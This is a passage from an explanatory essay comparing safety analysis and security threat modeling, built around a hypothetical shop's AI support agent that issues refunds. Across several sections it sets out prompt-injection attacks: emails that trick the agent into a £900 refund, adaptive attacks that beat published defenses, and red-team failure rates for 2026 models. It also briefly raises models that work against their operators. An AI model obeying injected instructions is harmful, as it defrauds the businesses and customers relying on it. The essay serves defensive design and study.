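The widest boundary includes the staff member's decision, so an analyst can ask what she needed to know. The analyst can also identify hazards that arise because two controllers can act on the same order. For example, the agent and a staff member might both refund the kettle, each unaware of the other's refund. In aviation, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002 after an onboard collision-avoidance system and a ground controller gave the pilots conflicting advice. Leveson writes that the failure to resolve these overlapping responsibilities contributed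 to the collision.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA of a tool that uses a language model to help with safety analysis. The controllers include the model, the software that validates its output, the gate that releases the finished report and an on-call engineer. One hazard is that the tool emails a report before anyone has resolved its validation errors. An analyst who looked only at the model would have no reason to consider when the report goes out.

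The shop has less control over the parts added by this widest boundary. It can choose a payment processor and negotiate what that company will check, but it doesn't design the processor's software. The shop's managers, rather than its developers, can decide how many cases a staff member has to review in an hour. Different people therefore have to act on different parts of the same hazard, much as the chemical plant's designers try to prevent releases while a regulator approves and inspects the plant.

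### Can designers leave out inconvenient harms?

When a system's boundary is based on control, designers can use it as an excuse to leave out harms that would be expensive to prevent. The shop can say that it doesn't control its customers, the AI company that it doesn't control what shops connect to its model, and the payment processor that it only carries out orders. All three might analyse their own systems carefully and still leave nobody responsible for the £900.

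Kroll and colleagues describe this in AI, where providers disclaim harms that occur after they supply a system. Companies may also put a person "in the loop" who takes the blame but has little control. When an Uber automated test car killed someone in 2018, the authorities charged its safety driver, although the automated system had also failed to recognize the victim.

Analysts can draw a boundary that leaves out serious harms even when they aren't looking for an excuse to do so. Carlucci and colleagues drew theirs around the AI company, so they listed losses to that company, such as stolen intellectual property. They treated loss of life, or of control over critical infrastructure, as losses to society, which is outside the boundary. They admit that this "appears to understate the stakes", but argue that combining the two levels would make the analysis too diffuse to produce useful requirements.

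Leveson agrees that designers can be responsible only for what they can control, but she argues that engineers should analyze the larger sociotechnical system, including people and organizations as well as machines, before they design its components. They can then give each component's designers the safety requirements for that component. A designer can then leave a harm out of her analysis if someone has already assigned it to another person, but not merely because it is inconvenient.

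Leveson also expects this approach to cost less. Engineers might be able to control a spacecraft launch hazard through the spacecraft, the launch site or the launch procedures. If they consider only the spacecraft, they may have to compromise its design to solve a problem that would be easier to solve elsewhere. Similarly, it may be easier to have the payment processor reject refunds to the wrong card than to make a model resist every possible malicious email.

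The order of STPA's steps offers some protection. The stakeholders agree on the losses before the analyst draws the boundary, and those losses can involve things the designers don't control. So the chemical plant's list still includes the deaths of nearby residents, even if their houses are in the environment. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to record any losses they deliberately exclude. Eclipse also advises teams to document hazards they can't control, because someone else may need to manage them.

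This protection depends on who the stakeholders are. According to *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), analysts typically carry out STPA with designers, managers, policymakers, engineers and operators. That list does not include the shop's customers or a stranger whose stolen card was used to place an order.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapt STPA to include people whom an agent affects indirectly. They ask what each person values and treat the opposite of each value as a possible loss. In their example, a calendar agent moves a work meeting because the user has an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, then reveals the appointment in an email to colleagues. The user values privacy, and the colleagues value hearing about changes promptly. The user suffers a serious loss even though there is no attacker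 and the calendar and email tools both work.

A wider boundary doesn't guarantee a more honest assessment of safety, as a hospital incident retold in *Setting a Safety Boundary* shows. A patient needed emergency medication from an automated drug dispenser just as its safety checks were coming back on after a software upgrade. A flood of messages stopped the dispenser, and its screen unhelpfully reported that a printer was not available. The staff worked out what had happened, sent runners for some of the drugs and found others in return bins. The medical staff left themselves outside the boundary and judged the system unsafe because the patient had nearly died. Hospital managers included the staff, which let them credit the system with the staff's improvisation, and they praised it because the patient had survived.

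Leveson's reply also requires someone with enough authority to divide the responsibilities. The shop's owner can do this for the developers and staff, and can negotiate with the payment processor. It is much less clear who could do it for an AI company and the separate businesses that connect its model to their tools, unless a regulator does.

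## What does each boundary reveal that the other misses?

The shop now has two drawings of its support agent. The security engineer's shows seven trust boundaries, while the safety analyst's shows one system boundary around the model, runtime, tools and staff. The drawings share many parts, but the engineer and the analyst are looking for different kinds of problems.

According to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), threat modeling aims to protect a system from its environment, whereas safety work aims to stop the system from harming its environment. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on how Chinese engineers should translate "safety" and "security", attributes the same contrast to Bloomfield and Rushby.

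| | Trust boundary | System boundary |
|---|---|---|
| What lies on each side | Parts with different privileges or degrees of trust | The system on one side, its environment on the other |
| Who places the line | A security engineer, by tracing data and access rights | A safety analyst, by asking what the designers control |
| What a crossing means | Data or a request has arrived that someone may need to check | The system is affecting its surroundings, or they are affecting it |
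| Direction of harm | Mostly from the outside in | Mostly from the inside out |
| Is there an adversary? | Yes | Not necessarily, though worst-case conditions can include one |
| What counts as failure | Someone gains access or influence that the policy denies them | The system enters a hazardous state, even if every part works |

The direction of harm is only a rule of thumb. A customer who tricks the agent into paying him £900 harms the shop itself, and Leveson's definition of a loss includes such harm. Many trust boundaries also run between two parts of the same system, so neither side is the environment.

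The shop's own records are more useful for predicting accidents than attacks. Kriaa (2016), in a thesis on industrial control systems, notes that accidental hazards are relatively stable over time, so past accidents are a reliable guide to them. Attacks are harder to predict because they depend on the attacker's skill and motivation. If the agent misread three of every thousand honest emails last month, it will probably misread them at about the same rate next month. The number of malicious emails that worked last month is a much poorer guide, because someone may find better wording tomorrow and send it a thousand times.

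### Why "safety" and "security" change meaning

A reader can't tell from the words "safety" and "security" alone which kind of analysis someone has done. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, reviewed existing definitions of both words and settled on two underlying distinctions, which give SEMA its name. System versus environment concerns where a risk comes from and what it harms, and malicious versus accidental concerns whether anyone intends the harm.

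Applied to the shop, the two distinctions give four kinds of risk:

| | Malicious | Accidental |
|---|---|---|
| The environment harms the system | A customer's email gets the agent to pay him £900 | Lightning cuts the power to the order database |
| The system harms its environment | A thief takes over the agent and emails customers a fake payment page | The agent tells a customer to keep using a cracked kettle |

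Most people would call the £900 email a security problem and the kettle advice a safety problem. They may disagree about the other two. The lightning could count as a security problem if security means protecting the system, but not if it means stopping malicious people.

Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet applied SEMA to definitions of safety and security from the power grid, nuclear power generation, and telecommunications and data networks, and found inconsistencies and overlaps. In nuclear power, the two terms mainly separate accidental causes from malicious ones. *A comparative approach to nuclear safety and nuclear security* (2009), from IRSN, a French institute that assesses nuclear risks, describes similar risks with different causes. Berg (2014) writes that nuclear safety and nuclear security both aim to protect people and the environment from releases of radiation. A release from a pipe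 is therefore a safety matter if the pipe corroded and a security matter if someone sabotaged it.

Engineers who run power grids commonly use "security" for the grid's ability to keep supplying customers after a line or power station suddenly fails. This meaning includes accidents as well as attacks, since either a storm or a saboteur can bring down a line. In data networks, the word usually refers to protection from unauthorized people, but priorities vary. Kriaa writes that traditional IT systems put confidentiality first and availability last, while industrial control systems reverse the order because an outage can damage equipment or kill someone.

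Translation adds to the confusion. Kriaa points out that German and Spanish each use one word for both safety and security, and Schön (2010), in *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité*, complains that the French *sécurité* translates both and confuses even well-informed readers. French also has *sûreté*, but sources differ on which word means which. IRSN uses *sûreté* for nuclear safety and *sécurité* for nuclear security. The French summary of Bieder and Pettersen Gould's *The Coupling of Safety and Security*, a book on hazardous industries, uses them the other way round.

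AI companies and researchers have inherited the problem. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) observes that people often use the two terms interchangeably, and that the *International AI Safety Report* counts preventing malicious use as part of safety. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) also uses "safety" to cover unacceptable outcomes from both accidents and attacks. If an AI company tells the shop that its model has passed safety testing, the shop should ask which of the four kinds of risk the tests covered. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* warns that borrowing established safety and security terms without the rigor behind them can create a false sense of assurance.

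### Four cases from the support agent

The phone-case email, which gets the agent to request £900 for the wrong card, should appear on both lists. The security engineer finds it by following the customer's text into the prompt and the model's output to the refund tool. In doing so, she also finds the delivery note, another way for a stranger's instructions to reach the model. The safety analyst starts from the hazard, a refund that breaks the shop's policy, and works back to its causes, which include the email, programming mistakes and badly informed staff.

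*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) describes cases like this as a causal chain. An adversary defeats a security objective, and the system then behaves abnormally, which may cause severe damage to users or valuable assets. The paper assigns the start of the chain to security and the resulting harm to safety. Both engineers would probably recommend adding a limit and a card check to the refund tool's code.

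Now suppose an honest customer writes that her kettle, order 4471, arrived cracked, and adds that her sister's kettle, order 4417, was fine. The model mixes up the numbers and requests a £35 refund for order 4417. The refund passes both checks that stopped the phone-case email, because the amount is under £100 and the money goes to the card used for that order. The refund tool pays the sister.

The security engineer could easily miss this error, because nobody has attacked anything. STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types, has no entry for a model that misreads an honest email. The safety analyst can write down "The agent requests a refund for an order that the customer did not complain about" without assuming an attacker. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* gives "benign errors" as its example of harms that safety covers and security doesn't.

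A security limit might happen to prevent this mistake. If the security engineer has already restricted the agent to the email sender's orders, to stop customers from snooping, the agent can't reach the sister's order. That restriction wouldn't help two sisters who share an account but pay with different cards.

In the third case, an outsider copies the order database. The security engineer is likely to consider this early, because the database is a data store and leaking data is one of STRIDE's six threats. The safety analyst may not consider it if his list of losses concerns refunds, since every refund is still correct. *The Opportunity to Regulate Cybersecurity in the EU (and the World)* (2022) gives the retrieval of personal information as an example of a failure with no direct safety element. The theft may well have an indirect one, because a thief who knows what each customer bought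 can write much more convincing complaints.

The analyst can fix part of this by adding "customers' details get out" to his list of losses. That would give him a reason to look for ways it could happen, but his control structure would not help him much, because it shows commands and feedback, and a thief who copies a backup file sends neither. A data-flow diagram that includes the backups shows the security engineer where to ask who can read them.

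In the last case, a customer with a genuine order asks whether she can keep using her cracked kettle until the new one arrives. The agent tells her it's fine as long as she doesn't fill it past the crack, and she gets an electric shock. She was who she claimed to be, she was allowed to ask, and the reply went to the right address without revealing anyone's secrets. Every check at the trust boundary between the customer and the runtime could work perfectly and still let the reply through.

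For the safety analyst, this is a system injuring someone in its environment, which is what the analyst is supposed to prevent. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* describes safety frameworks as better suited than threat modeling to harms of this sort. The analyst can still overlook it, however. A shop that regards the agent as a refund system might list only financial losses, and a limit in the refund tool has no effect on what the agent writes to customers.

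An attack can also succeed without doing much harm. A customer might trick the agent into writing dangerous instructions just to post a screenshot. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* treats the contest over a model's guardrails, the measures meant to prevent harmful output, as a security problem even while the harm to the outside world remains moderate.

### Can one analysis find everything?

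*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* suggests that a safety framework can often include the threat model, because a threat is one type of hazard. All four of the shop's cases would fit into a safety analysis that listed enough losses, but the analyst might not find the particular ways an attacker could cause those losses.

STPA-Sec is an attempt to analyze both safety and security with one method. According to *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, Young and Leveson presented it in 2013 as an extension of STPA for security. The analyst follows the steps of STPA but also looks for vulnerable states and insecure control actions, and considers both deliberate and accidental causes of each action.

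For the shop, one entry would be "The agent requests a refund of more than £100." Its possible causes include a programming mistake, a misread email, the phone-case email and an order record that someone has altered. The analyst addresses all of them with one constraint, that the refund tool must never pay more than £100.

The argument for working in this order is that the shop controls its own software but not who attacks it. It often can't tell whether a customer who gave the wrong order number lied or mistyped, but the limit works either way. There are also far fewer ways for a refund to be wrong than emails that could make it wrong.

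Safety analysts also have reason to consider attackers, because attackers can target the protection itself. *If It Is Not Secure, It Is Not Safe* (StJohn-Green, 2019) cites the first reported cyberattack on a safety instrumented system, which is equipment that brings an industrial process to a safe state when something goes wrong. A safety argument that relies on such equipment no longer holds if an attacker can alter the equipment. Similarly, the £100 limit is no use if an outsider can edit the refund tool's settings.

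Some security engineers object that STPA-Sec begins too far from the details of real attacks. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* argues that the method leaves out issues critical for security but not for safety, such as data confidentiality, and gives analysts little help in identifying information security problems. Stakeholders can address the first problem fairly easily by adding a data leak to the list of losses. The second is harder to address. The entry "An outsider causes the agent to request a refund" is correct, but someone still has to trace the data to find out that delivery notes end up in the prompt.

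The paper therefore adds data flows to STPA-Sec. An earlier version, *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020), applies both the original method and the extended one to a digital car key and compares the results. The comparison covers only one system, and the people who analyzed it had designed one of the two methods, so it is weak evidence about what other engineers would find.

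Industrial case studies by Tuma and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that starting with what matters most may change which threats people miss rather than how many. Participants who considered risk first found more of the serious threats and fewer of the minor ones, but participants found the same number of threats in a given time with both techniques. Their security expertise had only a small effect. The evidence is indirect because neither technique was STPA-Sec. The security engineers' objection still has some force, since an attacker can combine several minor weaknesses into a serious attack.

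Researchers have proposed many other ways to combine the two analyses. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (Nicoletti, Peppelman and colleagues, 2021) compares fourteen formal methods for modeling failures and attacks together. *SAFE and Secure* presents a hazard analysis that separates the immediate effect of an error from its cause. In the shop, the effect might be that the wrong amount reaches the refund tool, and an analyst could study that effect once, whether a bug or a thief caused it. Kriaa's own method, S-cube, takes a model of an industrial system's design and automatically generates the sequences of failures and attacks that could lead to an accident.

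Johnson (2020), in *Assuring Safety and Security*, recommends keeping the two disciplines separate and having them exchange specific information at agreed points. Johnson tried this on case studies, including an insulin pump, and a partial evaluation found it somewhat useful for working out how the two kinds of risk were related. This would probably suit the shop, which already has two engineers with different training. The security engineer could tell the analyst about the delivery notes, and the analyst could tell her that refunding the wrong sister is a loss.

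Safety and security analysts need to talk to each other because a measure that reduces one kind of risk can make the other worse. Kriaa describes a luxury car that was stolen unusually often. Its doors were designed to unlock if the car rolled over, which it detected from the weight on its roof, so thieves jumped on the roof to unlock them. The shop could make a similar mistake by having the agent explain exactly why it refused each refund. The explanations would help honest customers correct their complaints, but they would also show a thief what to write next.

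Other measures help against both accidents and attacks. Kriaa gives the example of a message authentication code, a short code attached to a message so that the receiver can detect tampering. It also detects accidental corruption, so engineers can use it in place of a separate error check. A backup copy of a part may help only against accidents, because the copy can have the same weakness as the original. If the shop runs a second copy of the model as a backup, the phone-case email will probably work on both copies.

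### Where the two lines meet

Suppose the shop draws its system boundary around everything it controls, including the model, runtime, refund tool, order database, website and staff. Two of its seven trust boundaries then lie on the system boundary. One is between the customer and the runtime, and the other is between the refund tool and the payment processor.

The other five trust boundaries are inside the system. The website, for instance, is an external entity on the data-flow diagram, but the shop controls it, so the safety analyst puts it inside. The most important crossing is between the runtime and the refund tool. The model is inside the system boundary because the shop has some control over it, but text from strangers can steer it, so the refund tool shouldn't pay whatever the model requests.

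One line wouldn't serve both purposes well. If the shop kept only the outer system boundary, the drawing wouldn't show that a £900 refund request needs a check. If it moved that boundary inward to leave out the model, the model's mistakes would be treated like the wind at the chemical plant, as something the designers must allow for but can't be expected to prevent.

The two boundaries also move for different reasons. If the shop takes the refund tool away from the agent and has staff issue every refund, the agent's privileges change but the system boundary stays the same. If the shop replaces the payment processor with its own card-handling software, the system boundary moves outward. The trust boundary around that software should stay, because the refund tool still doesn't need to read card numbers.

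The shop may also have to rely on parts that are outside the system boundary. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. In the example, a company called RobotCorp uses an AI coding agent. The safety case covers the agent as RobotCorp has configured it, but treats the underlying Gemini 2.5 agent, as supplied, as part of the environment, so it relies on the supplied agent without assuring it.

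This honestly records what RobotCorp can and can't vouch for. A security engineer would still call the supplied agent trusted if its misbehavior could defeat RobotCorp's security policy. The shop could divide its rented model in the same way, vouching for its own instructions and tools but not for the AI company's training. But if the refund tool paid every request, the shop would depend just as heavily on that training, and the phone-case email could still cost it £900.

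## Can a language model be a trusted component?

In the simple version of the shop's agent, the model is already trusted, because the refund tool pays any refund the model outputs. The shop still has to find out whether the model is trustworthy enough for that job. This depends on how often a stranger's email can change what the model does, and on whether the shop can accept that happening even rarely.

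### Reasons to rely on the model

AI companies train their models to rank instructions by source. OpenAI ranks system-level rules first, then instructions from the developer who builds the application (here the shop), then the user's, and finally text that arrives through a tool. To teach this, a company gives the model many prompts with conflicting instructions, such as a policy limiting refunds to £100 and a message with an instruction to refund £900, and rewards outputs that follow the higher-ranked instruction.

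OpenAI reports that such training raised the score of GPT-5-Mini, one of its smaller models, from 0.83 to 0.95 out of 1 on conflicts between a developer's instructions and a user's. On conflicts between system and developer instructions, the score stayed at 0.86. The model's win rate in ordinary chat against an older model, o1, fell from 0.71 to 0.66, so the training may have made it slightly worse at chat.

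A model can also judge context that fixed rules can't. Honest customers' emails often contain instructions, such as "Please refund my card" or "ignore my last email, I found the receipt". A filter that deleted everything phrased as a command would delete much of what customers ask for. The agent has to distinguish these requests from the phone-case email. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes a similar use of judgment in an assistant that can run commands on a computer. Simple rules let routine commands through, and a language model compares ambiguous or riskier ones with what the user asked for.

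The shop has to rely on the model for some of its work. No rule in the refund tool can determine whether the kettle arrived cracked or the customer dropped it, and no simple rule can check a reply about whether the kettle is safe to use. Staff could read every email and every reply, but then the agent would save them very little work.

AI companies rely heavily on training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model released in September, calls alignment the "primary lever" for preventing misaligned behavior, with monitoring as an additional layer. Alignment here means getting a model to act as its developers and users intend.

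Some of the report's tests resemble the shop's business. OpenAI put its models to work in simulated offices with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar records, but every task could be completed safely. The rate of unauthorized transactions was 6.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 38.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt included a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, the rates fell to 4.3% and 7.4%. A shop would still worry about a 4.3% rate, even though the tests were deliberately hard.

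### What a database enforces and a prompt doesn't

David C, in his post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack, SQL injection. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. Suppose the shop's website lets customers look up an order by typing its number, and the programmer builds each query by pasting the customer's text into a line of SQL. Typing 4471 returns order 4471, but a thief can type 4471 followed by SQL that means "or any order". The database receives all of this as one line of text, runs it and returns every order in the shop.

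A parameterized query prevents this attack. The program sends the database a query with a gap where the order number belongs, and sends the customer's text separately to fill the gap. The database determines what the query does without using the customer's text, so it treats the thief's SQL as an order number that matches nothing. This works whatever the thief types, so nobody has to predict the input.

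A prompt has no such gap. The runtime can add markers between the shop's instructions and the email, and stop customers from typing the real markers. But the markers are tokens too, and the model computes the next token from the whole sequence. Training makes text after the email marker less likely to act as an instruction, but nothing in the computation prevents it from doing so.

The shop wouldn't want complete separation anyway. The order number in the refund call and the reason for the refund both have to come from the customer's email. If the email had no effect on the output, the agent would be useless. The shop wants the email to affect the output in some ways and not in others, and the model can rely only on learned tendencies to distinguish them.

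David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection the way parameterized queries prevent SQL injection. He sees detecting attacks, training models to prioritize instructions and marking data as data as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't have one. He is even more wary of blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because attackers can reword them endlessly. He also worries about timing. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, because so many websites had adopted SQL without protecting themselves.

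People have no enforced boundary in their heads either, and shops still employ assistants even though a confident caller can talk one into a refund. The comparison is fair up to a point. But an assistant who hears 200 versions of the same story will get suspicious, and a story that fools her probably won't fool every other assistant in the country. Many shops can rent the same model, so a story that works on it in one shop may work in the others. Anthropic warns that a single malicious text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it.

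### Twelve defenses and the attacks that beat them

Even without an enforced separation, better prompts, training or filters might stop nearly every attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defenses, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get output that the model's developer has forbidden. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but their tests had typically used a fixed list of known attacks or general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defense.

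Nasr and colleagues chose and tuned an attack for each defense and did not tightly limit computing power. In each automated attack, a program repeatedly proposes wordings, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the scores to propose better wordings. In the search version, a language model keeps rewriting the most promising attempts. In the reinforcement-learning version, the researchers also train the attacking model on its own scores. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

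| Kind of defense | How it works | Defenses tested | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks or repeats the trusted instructions, or adds a protective prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | Has a separate model flag suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Above 90%, except 71% for PIGuard |
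| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden test to see whether the text redirects the model | Data Sentinel, MELON | Beat Data Sentinel every time; up to 95% for MELON |

Prompt Sandwiching is a defense that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on the original task. Attackers got past it by presenting the malicious action as a required step in that task. In the shop example, an attacker could write in an email that the system must verify the customer's new card with a £900 test refund before it can deal with his £12 phone case. Repeating "handle this customer's complaint" at the end of the prompt would not stop this attack.

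MELON runs the model once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the same tool call appears both times, it probably came from the untrusted text. The search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without using any knowledge of how it worked. When the attacking program could use MELON's published design, it wrote text telling any system that was only writing a summary to disregard the malicious instructions, and the success rate rose to 95%.

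Training against known attacks did no better. MetaSecAlign's reported failure rate was 2% on a fixed set of attacks but 96% under the adapted search attack.

These percentages can't be used to rank the defenses, because the tests differed. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers more help than a dishonest customer would have, including the filters' confidence scores. But people with only limited feedback also did well. Collectively, the human participants succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having because they stop some less sophisticated attacks.

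### How well do the 2026 models resist?

AI companies have since changed how they train their models. Nasr and colleagues noted that training had made image-recognition systems meaningfully robust only when it kept generating new attacks against the current system. OpenAI takes a similar approach to language models with *GPT-Red* (2026), an automated attacker that improves through self-play. OpenAI trains its other models to withstand GPT-Red's attacks.

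In OpenAI's tests of instructions hidden in emails, web pages and similar content, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of attacks and GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79%. Astra also resisted 99.99% of direct attempts by a user to override higher-ranked instructions. These figures may overstate the model's resistance because GPT-Red was used in both the training and the tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* also says of the earlier GPT-5.6 results that such percentages count attempts in test environments, not the chance of a breach in real use.

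Outside attackers provide a harder test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the public competitions that Gray Swan, a security company, uses to collect attacks. In that competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Every model failed, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models weren't reliably more resistant.

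The contestants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks with a single message. Contestants also had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing the attack. A thief who writes to the shop wouldn't need to do this, because he reads the reply himself.

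OpenAI and Anthropic have both tested later models on attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. With its safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra had an estimated 8.5% chance of failing at least once in 15 attempts, averaged over the tasks. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, had a 2.0% chance of failing at least once in 15 attempts without added safeguards, and a 0.2% chance of failing on a single attempt. These results aren't directly comparable because the companies used different sets of attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, which both companies tested, had a 20.0% chance of failing in Anthropic's test and a 27.0% chance in OpenAI's.

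The choice of model matters because models differ widely in how well they resist prompt injection. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from the company's private tests, covered 78 models by late 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection, failing 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download and run, failed 94.3% of the time.

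Anthropic also tested Opus 5 against attackers who refined their methods, in three settings. The results below are for the model in its extended-thinking mode, where it writes out some reasoning before it acts:

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success | Scenarios with a success after adding safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
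| Operating a computer screen | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Using a web browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Opus 5 resists attacks much better than the previous model, Opus 4.8. In the browser tests, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 81 of the 129 scenarios without safeguards. But the attacker in the coding tests had practiced on earlier models, so those results may understate what an attacker could do after practicing on Opus 5 itself.

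The last figure in the table, zero, got the most attention. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* calls it a big deal, given OpenAI's admission the previous December that nobody may ever fully solve the problem. But that test included two safeguards, one that inspected text on its way to the model and one that blocked dangerous tool calls. Without them, the model failed in 11 scenarios. Anthropic says an attack has to beat the two safeguards independently, which is a good reason to have both. But ten attempts per scenario is not many, and Nasr and colleagues had also beaten combinations of filters.

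### Two hundred emails

A low failure rate is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. Suppose each malicious email has probability p of getting a £900 refund, and a customer sends n of them. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the chances of another, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

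With p = 1% and n = 200, the customer's chance is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. With p = 0.2%, the single-attempt figure for Opus 5, it is about 33%. To keep the chance below 1% in 200 attempts, the shop would need a model that failed at most about once in 20,000 attempts.

Real attempts aren't independent, though, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. Its answer is too high when failure rates differ widely between targets. If one of a hundred shops falls for every malicious email and the other 99 never do, the average failure rate is 1%. After 200 emails to each shop, the formula predicts that 87 shops will have lost money, but only one will have.

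In the computer-screen tests of Opus 5, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, about nine of the 14 scenarios would have had at least one success.

Older models show the effect too. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. VentureBeat reported later figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen, which rose from 17.8% after one attempt to 78.6% after 200, or 57.1% with safeguards. The rates for repeated attempts are all lower than independence would predict, but still high enough to worry a shop.

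Sending the same email again may also add little, because the model is likely to respond in much the same way. But an attacker who learns from his failures can raise p as he goes, which makes the formula's answer too low. In Gray Swan's competition, the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in step with the number of attempts, so the contestants as a group weren't running out of ideas. Some of their strategies worked on 21 of the 41 tasks and on several families of models, so a thief who finds an email that works on one shop has reason to try it on others.

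The shop can reduce n, the number of attempts an attacker gets. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually have to refine their attacks and the early failures may reveal them. If the shop blocks a sender after a few strange requests, he gets fewer attempts, although he can get more by opening another email account.

### A boundary or an extra layer?

Trained resistance is a defense-in-depth feature, like User Account Control in Windows, and not a boundary.

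Ordinary code fails too, so a language model's failure rate alone doesn't settle whether it can be a trusted component. A £100 limit in the refund tool could have a bug that allows two £60 refunds on one order. But once a developer fixes the bug, the fix holds however the next customer words an email. If an AI company trains its model on an email that won an improper refund, the failure rate falls, but the company still can't say which other wordings would work.

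The companies' own statements mostly agree. OpenAI writes that finding no failures in its tests "does not establish that the model will respect every restriction in other settings". Google says system prompts alone can't solve prompt injection, and it puts fixed rules outside the model because no detector catches every attempt.

A more resistant model still makes attacks more expensive, which may be enough to make a thief choose another target. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend on jailbreaking each of four leading models to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak that cost less than an estimated $14,000. Misdirecting a refund is a different kind of attack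 and may be much cheaper. Even at $14,000, a thief could recover the money by using the same email against enough shops.

How far the shop should trust the model depends on how much harm a mistake could do and whether anything else could do the job. The shop can reasonably let the model decide whether a £35 kettle complaint is believable, as long as somebody notices if wrong decisions start to add up. It shouldn't rely on the model to enforce the £100 limit, because one email that tricks the model could cost far more, and a few lines of code can enforce the limit better. Whether a customer can safely use a cracked kettle is a harder question, since code can't check the answer and a wrong one could injure her. David C advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. The shop could have the agent pass the safety question to staff.

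## What are the alternatives to trusting the model?

The shop can keep using the model without relying on it to enforce the £100 limit, but its engineers still need a working assumption about how the model might fail. Security papers on agents mostly make one of three:

| The model is | Assumption | Failures covered | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest deputy | Its output follows the shop's instructions unless someone's text misleads it | Prompt injection | Limit what the agent can do while outsiders' text is in the prompt |
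| An untrusted parser and planner | Any output could be wrong, so each tool call is only a proposal | Injection, mistakes and tampering with the model, if they lead to a forbidden call | Check every call in code outside the model |
| Capable of any behavior | It may produce the most harmful output possible | The same, plus attacks on the checks and harm through replies or notes to staff | Check every output that matters, and build the checks to withstand attack |

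"Honest" is shorthand for saying that the AI company has trained the model to produce the output the shop wants, so only an outsider can cause a bad refund.

An engineer who treats the model as an honest deputy will ask why the customer's words in the phone-case email had so much influence over the refund tool. If she treats the model as an untrusted parser and planner, she doesn't need to know, because a check in code refuses the £900 call whatever caused it. If she assumes the model is capable of anything, she also asks what it could do after the refusal. It might request nine refunds of £100, or tell a staff member that the customer is owed £900. Some safety researchers also plan for a model that works against its operators without any outsider's help.

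### A compiler with two masters

The first assumption has a long history in computer security. A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party induces to misuse its authority. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

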